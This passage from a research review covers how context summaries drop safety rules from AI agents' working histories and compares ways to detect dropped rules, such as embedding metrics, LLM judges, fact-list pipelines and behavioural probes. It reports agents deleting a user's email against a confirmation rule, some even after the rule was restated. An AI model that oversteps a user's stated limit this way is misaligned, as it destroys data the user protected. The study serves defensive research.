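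Both remedies depend on recognizing the rule, which is harder when it is worded as a fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues rewrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asked GPT-5.4-mini to identify them. It found every rule worded as a command, a condition or a passive sentence, but only 62% of those worded as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". They then had the model estimate whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe. This raised the share of plain statements it found to 90%, although it missed a few rules in the other forms. Plain statements made up about half of 564 sentences from official drug warnings.

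The extractor in Wang and colleagues' study reads only what the user writes, so it would miss company rules that reach the agent through a stored memory or a document it opens. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 45 points for rules from memory and 33 points for rules from a tool's output. Violations did not rise for rules in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the test system left out of compaction. A list of constraints also needs a way to remove rules, or the agent will keep following ones that the user has withdrawn.

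Agents may break a rule even when it is in their context. In the inbox test, agents still deleted email in 13% of sessions after the user restated the rule, while agents in Chen's main experiment never broke a pinned rule. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the summaries may also explain part of the gap. If a summary omits the rule and also wrongly describes the job as deleting emails, restoring the rule corrects only the omission and leaves the agent with conflicting instructions.

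### Do closeness and constraint survival come apart?

A summary that omits one short rule should still score well on the usual measures, because one clause barely changes an embedding and a forward entailment check tests only whether the source supports what the summary states. Existing studies provide only indirect evidence on whether this happens with real summaries.

In *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, Baxi (2025) measured whether models kept their answers within 35 words, and had three LLM judges rate how well each answer explained a concept such as photosynthesis. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.193, and Baxi calls them statistically independent. The study doesn't directly test whether summaries lose safety constraints, because Baxi shortened the prompts but didn't compare any shortened text with its source or check whether a rule was still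 in it.

The correlation doesn't show independence either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.025 to 0.396, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a moderate one. The judges agreed poorly on accuracy, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, and noisy ratings tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. Baxi also gives the number of experiments as 72 in some places and 81 in others.

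Zerhoudi and colleagues compared ways of cutting 50 sets of instructions to half their length and measured how much of each kind of content survived. One method keeps only the most recent text. Their own method, TypeCompact, classifies each item and then pins the constraints and procedures.

| Content | Most recent text | TypeCompact |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Procedures | 0.80 | 1.00 |
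| Facts | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Preferences | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Past events | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.77 |

TypeCompact lost none of the constraints and keeping the most recent text lost 42%, yet TypeCompact's average is only slightly higher. If we leave the constraints out, the order reverses, with 0.78 for the most recent text and 0.71 for TypeCompact. A measure that mainly reflects how much ordinary content survived could therefore give a higher score to the text that lost more constraints. TypeCompact's perfect constraint score should be discounted somewhat, because the same classifier decided which items to pin and which to count as constraints. Even so, the comparison shows that two texts can keep similar amounts of content overall but very different shares of the constraints.

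These figures are shares of surviving items, not cosine similarities or entailment probabilities. None of these studies scores the same summaries both by embedding or NLI and by whether the constraint survived, so none directly tests whether those metrics detect lost constraints. The closest evidence is Frias's experiment with deleted constraints, in which cosine similarity detected the deletions no better than chance, but it used short instructions rather than summaries of long sessions.

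ConPact's summaries would suit such a test because each one is already labeled for whether the constraint survived. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the similarity score detects lost rules about as well as chance. The test would need to compare summaries of similar length, because a longer summary has more room for the rule and may also be more similar to its source overall. Otherwise, the score could seem to detect missing rules when it was mostly measuring length.

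## Which checks can find a dropped constraint?

To find a dropped constraint, a check has to compare the summary with something that still contains the constraint. That can be a reference summary, the source, a list of statements taken from the source, or the actions of a reader who knows the constraint.

### Comparing the summary with a reference

Many older metrics compare a summary with one that a person has written. BERTScore does this with an embedding for every token, and it makes the comparison in both directions:

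- Precision takes each token of the summary, finds the most similar token in the reference, and averages these similarities.
- Recall takes each token of the reference, finds the most similar token in the summary, and averages these.

The F score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). If a summary drops a rule that the reference contains, recall should fall, because the rule's words no longer have good matches. Precision depends only on what the summary still contains, so it can rise if the dropped sentence had matched the reference badly. If P and R both start at 0.90 and dropping the rule moves them to 0.94 and 0.86, F still rounds to 0.90.

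He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, found this pattern in real summaries. They took human-written summaries of 100 news articles, cut more and more words off the end, and compared what was left with ten other human summaries of each article. BERTScore's precision rose enough to offset the fall in recall, so its F score didn't drop. The researchers suspect that different people's summaries of an article tend to begin alike and diverge later, so cutting the end removes the part that matches worst. Some versions of ROUGE failed the same test. But when the researchers cut words from translations that differed from their references by only a few words, every metric's score fell.

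He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F together, or giving recall more weight. But in another of their tests, BERTScore's recall scored a plain copy of the source at least as high as a properly written text. These experiments used the embedding models of 2022, but newer embeddings don't change which direction each score measures.

Recall can also detect a lost rule only if the reference contains it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in another. In the first, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Chen, Pan and colleagues point out in *Slipstream* (2026) that an AI agent's working history has no reference summary.

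### Asking a language model what is missing

Without a reference, the obvious approach is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything is missing. UniEval, an early relative of this method, is a model that scores summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them. He et al. replaced each summary with a short text that merely claimed to be coherent, consistent and relevant. Although this text left out everything in the article, UniEval's average overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905.

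In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 newer models on the simplest version of the task. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, showed each model the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were missing.

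The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on the code changes, where no model exceeded 40%. An ordinary file-comparison program would get all of these right.

The same models were much better at finding additions. Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines into the poems and code changes instead of deleting any, and three models found them with F1 scores of at least 86%. The models' scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions.

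The suggested explanation is that transformers, the networks behind these models, use an attention mechanism that looks up tokens in the input, and a deleted line has no tokens to look up. Marking each deletion with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. But a placeholder also marks the location of the omission, so it could help for other reasons. Placeholders wouldn't help in a real check, because anyone who could place one would already have found the omission.

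Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in the poems and number sequences, which is a bad sign for finding one lost rule in a long history. But all of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may do much better on plain deletions. A real summary is also harder to check than a plain deletion because it rewords what it keeps.

### Judges of clinical notes

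Fox and colleagues tested omissions in reworded text as part of their work on AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Leaving out an allergy is similar to dropping a safety constraint, since the reader needs both to know what not to do.

The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they recommend a method they designed. The company therefore has an interest in the finding that ordinary judges fail. But the researchers released the test notes, prompts and judgements, and one of the judges that did badly is from Composo's own production system.

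They first repaired notes to match a list of facts from the transcript. From these they made 293 copies that each lacked the main statement of one fact, and 202 that each had something added or altered. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Eight versions of an LLM judge then scored the notes. The versions differed in whether the prompt asked only about support or also about completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores below its sound copy, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would average 0.5.

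The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Part of this gap comes from their instructions. Four of the judges were told to check only whether the transcript supported the note. Deleting content from a note doesn't make the rest unsupported, so 0.5 is the correct result for them. The four judges that were also told to check completeness are a fairer test, and they scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

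Paired discrimination is also easier than the real task, because someone checking a real note has no perfect copy to compare it with. On single notes, the yes-or-no judges told to check completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the sound ones.

Better instructions helped a little. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and with it the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting the line lowered that to 13.1%, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings. Automatic prompt optimization, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, produced no gain that persisted on new notes under the same settings.

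Letting the model reason before it answered helped more. On a held-out part of the test, it raised one judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Discrimination on added or altered content also rose, and the gap between the two kinds of error grew.

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. The task was different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

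### Listing the facts first

Asking "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look for. Detection improved when the researchers turned this into a series of questions about particular facts. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by how serious it would be to lose them.
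3. A model checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

One of the optimizer's prompts also told the model to list the facts and then check them in a single call. This prompt did poorly until the researchers let the model reason at length. The model then gave nearly all sound notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged every note that scored lower.

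| Method | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Composo's production judge | 0.886 | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Four-step pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
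| List and check in a single call | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline's paired figures come from the average of its fact checks, and its flags come from the rule in step 4. The flag rates in the last row combine three runs by majority vote. Single runs flagged 38.6% to 41.0% of the flawed notes, with false alarm rates of 6.2% to 9.8%.

The pipeline's list of facts explains only part of the improvement. When an ordinary judge received the list but still gave one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634 on the held-out notes. Giving a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

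Both methods still miss most omissions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag 74 of these and 19 of the 700 sound notes, so about four in five of its warnings would be right. But 226 of the 907 unflagged notes, or 25%, would still have an omission, compared with 30% of all notes before the check. With the single call, 22% of unflagged notes would have one. A warning is therefore worth acting on, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that nothing was omitted.

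Detection was better for facts graded critical, at 39.7% for the pipeline and 58.9% for the single call. It was worst when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single call flagged four. These misses matter less for a safety constraint, since a rule stated anywhere in the summary may still guide the agent, but they can be more serious in a medical note, where a doctor may look for an allergy under only one heading.

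On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single call, because real notes leave out many things, not just one planted fact. With a new threshold, the single call caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. No setting has been shown to keep the pipeline's rate below 10% on real notes.

The choice of model also matters, and most of the results come from one GPT-family model. A Gemini-family judge with an ordinary completeness prompt found about 20% of the omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, which no ordinary GPT judge achieved. The comparison is uneven because the Gemini judge had to use some reasoning, but the result suggests that stronger or more thorough judges may need less help from a list.

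No outside clinician has checked the individual omissions. A physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but that physician is one of the paper's authors and designed the study.

### Reverse entailment for single statements

The pipeline's third step is a form of reverse entailment, with the summary as the premise. It tests one statement at a time, so it doesn't reject every summary that leaves something out.

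It can also distinguish two versions of the inbox instruction that have the same coverage. For the hypothesis "The assistant must not delete anything until the user confirms," the correct label is "neutral" for version (b), which drops the rule, and "contradiction" for version (c), which reverses it.

The idea of checking a summary against a list is much older than language models. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarize the same text. Annotators then divide the summaries into small units of content and give each unit a weight equal to the number of people who included it. The original score is

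Pyramid score = (total weight of the units in the summary) / (highest total possible with that many units)

This lets ordinary readers decide what is important, but it can undervalue a rule that few of them mention. Suppose four people summarize a longer version of the inbox conversation. All four mention the request for suggestions, three mention the newsletters, two mention the invoices and one mentions the confirmation rule. A summary that includes everything except the rule has a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. No three units have a higher total, so it gets a perfect score of 1.

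MED-OMIT (2023) used fact lists to find omissions in medical summaries. Fox and colleagues, who call it the direct ancestor of their method, report that it also weighted the facts by importance. Their own contribution was to show that such a list recovers omissions that an ordinary judge misses.

### Changing the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method of Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary contains a fact. Instead of asking a model, it changes the fact in the source and measures whether the summary becomes less likely. A summary that expresses the fact should fit the altered source less well.

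A language model assigns a probability to each token of the existing summary S, given the source X and the tokens before it. The average of their logarithms is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the summary. The method then replaces the chosen fact to get an altered source X′ and computes

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary depends on the fact, and a Δ near 0 suggests that the summary omits it. For example, suppose we change the confirmation rule in the inbox instruction to "Delete things whenever you like". With made-up numbers, the average for the faithful paraphrase (a) might fall from −1.20 to −1.45, which gives Δ = 0.25. For version (b), it might fall from −1.10 to −1.12, which gives Δ = 0.02.

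The test set has 80 pairs of meeting summaries. Each pair has one summary with a particular fact and one without it. Averaged over up to three replacements per fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on which of four open models supplied the probabilities. The next best method, the entailment model that checked single facts, reached 0.640.

The replaced fact seems to be responsible. When the researchers used a replacement meant for a different example, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, while deleting an unrelated passage from the source gave results near chance.

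But the score also responds to wording. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source gave the right ranking, but changing it to "straightforward", which means nearly the same thing, reversed it. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average effect of harmless rewordings. AUROC then fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, compared with 0.713 to 0.779 for the uncorrected method with one replacement per fact. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrected figures use only 76 of the 80 pairs. Still, they are slightly below the entailment model's 0.640, so much of the method's advantage may come from matching words. If a summary thoroughly reworded a rule, the score could wrongly suggest that the rule was missing.

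The test set is also small, and 12 of its pairs have construction errors. Leaving these out changed the results very little.

### Why do the two studies differ?

Checking single facts worked fairly well for clinical notes, with a paired discrimination of 0.795, but poorly for meeting summaries, with an AUROC of 0.640. Part of this gap comes from using different statistics. Paired discrimination compares a flawed text only with its own sound copy, whereas AUROC compares it with every sound text in the test, including those about other subjects, which usually makes AUROC lower. For example, COVERAGE-TRACE ranked 72 of the 80 pairs correctly (90%) with one of its four models, but had an AUROC of 0.825. The best ordinary judge of clinical notes scored 0.634 on pairs and 0.575 on a measure equivalent to AUROC.

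The omissions also differed. The clinical notes lack the main statement of a fact, while the "omitted" versions in the examples that Karkehabadi and colleagues print keep a vaguer form of the fact. "Nearly three quarters" of schools becomes "a large share", and "six years" becomes "several years". An entailment model has to detect that a large share need not be three quarters, which is harder than detecting that a summary doesn't mention schools.

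The checkers also differed in strength. A large GPT-family model checked the clinical facts, while DeBERTa, a much smaller and older entailment model, checked the meeting summaries. But DeBERTa had one advantage, because it was given the fact to look for, while the clinical pipeline had to find the important facts itself. Nobody has tried both methods on the same texts, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

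A summary may drop a safety constraint such as the confirmation rule completely, or it may turn it into "be careful when deleting emails". *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) calls the vaguer version a weakening and lists it separately from omissions, changed values and reversed negations. The meeting summaries suggest that a weakened rule will be harder to detect than a missing one.

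### How an average hides a loss

A check of single statements gives a verdict on each one, and people usually average these verdicts to judge the whole summary. A summary that keeps 19 of 20 statements has a coverage of 0.95, whether it lost the confirmation rule or the name of a newsletter.

Trukhina and Vashkelis propose giving each statement a a weight w(a) for its importance:

weighted recall = (total weight of the statements that survive) / (total weight of all the statements)

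If the constraint has weight 10 and the other 19 statements have weight 1, losing the constraint gives 19/29, or 0.66. That looks like a serious loss, but the effect depends on the length of the list:

| Statements | Weight of the constraint | Score after losing only the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 |

If one constraint is dropped from n statements and every other statement has a weight of 1, the score falls below a passing mark θ only when the constraint's weight is greater than (n − 1)(1 − θ)/θ. For a passing mark of 0.9, the weight must be greater than 2.1 with 20 statements and 22.1 with 200. A weight of 10 with 200 statements gives about the same score as no weighting with 20.

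With any fixed weight, losing enough minor details also lowers the score as much as losing the constraint does. In the list of 20, a summary that keeps the constraint but loses ten minor details scores (10 + 9)/29, which is again 0.66. The two summaries get the same score, although only the one that drops the constraint might lead an agent to delete somebody's mail.

A simple alternative is to fail any summary that loses a critical statement, however much else it keeps. Fox and colleagues compared this rule with averaging on the same verdicts, for 131 notes with omissions and 47 sound ones. Average coverage was 0.929 for the flawed notes and 0.953 for the sound ones, so the two groups are hard to separate with a threshold. With false alarms at 2.1%, averaging found 7.6% of the flawed notes and the rule found 20.6%. The researchers thought of the rule after seeing these results, so the comparison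 might overstate its advantage, but it also worked on the larger set of notes.

The rule works only if the critical list is short. When the researchers extended it to facts of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the flawed notes but also flagged 35.7% of the sound ones, since a good note leaves out many such facts. Mistakes by the checker add up as well. If it wrongly reports a surviving statement as missing with probability e, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm among m statements is

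1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

If the chance of a mistake on each statement is e = 0.01 and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5% with 5 statements and 33% with 40. The main advantage of averaging is that one such mistake hardly changes the score. Averaging may be the better choice for news summaries, where no single fact is essential.

### Testing what a reader does

Behavioural probes give a reader only the summary and test whether the reader still follows the constraint. A probe can be a question with one answer that follows the constraint and one that breaks it, as in ConPact, or a request that tempts an agent to break it, as in *Governance Decay*. Unlike an entailment check, a probe can also detect when the constraint is in the summary but the reader ignores it.

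Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest a probe that needs no agent. A model given only the summary reconstructs the list of commitments, and the evaluator compares it with the original. They propose this partly because of a weakness in their small experiment, in which they wrote the five test cases, the compressed versions and the answer key themselves. Ordinary prose summaries kept 61% of the critical commitments on average, and more structured ones kept all of them, but an independent reader might not have recovered as many.

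For the inbox, a more realistic probe would give the summary to an agent in a simulated mailbox, tell it to continue, and record whether it deletes anything. One run isn't enough, because agents in the inbox test by Wang and colleagues deleted email in only 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the rule. If every such summary led to a deletion in 37% of runs, a single run would miss the problem 63% of the time, five runs about 10% (0.63⁵), and ten runs about 1%.

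A deletion doesn't prove that the summary lost the rule, because agents also deleted email in 8% of the sessions where the rule survived. At that rate, the chance of at least one deletion in five runs is 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%. Running the same probe with the full history helps show whether the summary is to blame. Asking the agent directly whether it may delete the emails takes less work, but the question might prompt it to be cautious.

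Slipstream, Chen and colleagues' system, runs a related check while an agent works. Normally an agent stops until its summary is ready and then continues from it, so any errors in the summary affect the agent's later behaviour. Slipstream lets the agent continue with the full history while another process writes the summary. An LLM judge then compares the summary with the steps the agent has just taken, checking that it agrees with what the agent is trying to do and includes the facts and constraints those steps relied on. If something is missing, the system corrects the summary before the agent uses it.

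On coding and web-research tasks, this improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The agent also ran up to 39.7% faster because it no longer had to wait. About 90% of the failures the researchers found after ordinary compaction were omissions. In one, the summary dropped the candidate who was the right answer, and the agent never considered him again.

The comparison covers only the steps the agent takes while the summary is being written, an average of 2.1 for web research and 3.7 for coding. Chen and colleagues argue that this is usually enough, because all the errors they observed in web research first affected the agent's behaviour within two steps, and 88% of those in coding did so within three.

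Those figures describe information the agent needed for its current work, but a prohibition may not affect anything until much later. If the agent is still reading newsletters when compaction happens, its next three steps will be the same with or without the confirmation rule. The judge would have no reason to look for the rule, and the agent might delete the emails 50 steps later.

### What each check needs, and who decides what matters

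The dollar figures below are costs per clinical note in the study by Fox and colleagues.

| Check | What it needs | Cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall against a reference | A reference that contains the rule | A human-written summary for each source | Rules that the reference leaves out |
| Open question to an LLM judge | The source and the summary | From about $0.004 | Most omissions |
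| List and check in a single call | The source, a model that reasons, and sound examples to set the threshold | $0.046 | Many omissions, and it doesn't name the missing fact |
| List, grade and check in steps | The source and a scale of importance | $0.45 | Rules that the list omits or grades too low |
| Reverse entailment | A list of statements | One run of an NLI model per statement | Unlisted rules, and possibly weakened ones |
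| COVERAGE-TRACE | A chosen fact, replacements for it, and token probabilities | Two to four model runs per fact | Rules whose loss it confuses with a change of wording |
| Behavioural probe | A safe test environment and a situation that tests the rule | Several agent runs | Rules that the situation doesn't involve |
| Slipstream | An agent that can continue while the summary is written | An extra judge call per compaction | Rules that matter only later |

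The methods that list facts were the worst at finding invented content, apart from the single call. Invented content doesn't remove anything from the list, so it shouldn't lower a coverage score. Anyone who uses such a method still needs a forward entailment check or an ordinary judge to look for false claims.

Nearly all of these checks also depend on someone's opinion of what is important. Karkehabadi and colleagues' method does not cover how to choose the facts. In the Pyramid method, the people who write the summaries unknowingly make that choice. In a behavioural probe, whoever designs the situation chooses, and in Slipstream the choice depends on what the agent happens to do next.

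Language models can choose which details are important, but not very consistently. When two models graded the importance of the same clinical details without written criteria, their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa 0.18). Two models with written criteria reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different details. A physician reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical and agreed with only one of the grades at first, then with six after considering the context.

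For safety, it seems better to list too many rules than too few. Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest treating a statement as safety-relevant if any one of several sources marks it, including a classifier, the model that extracts the statements and a human reviewer. One mistake is then less likely to remove a rule from the list. But if losing any listed rule fails a summary, a longer list means more false alarms.

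The person who gave the instruction often knows best which parts are essential, and could mark "Don't delete anything until I confirm" as a rule. Once the system has a reliable list of rules, it can attach the list to every summary, and it no longer matters much whether the summary repeats them. A check is then more useful for finding sentences in the summary that conflict with the rules, such as "The task is to delete old newsletters".
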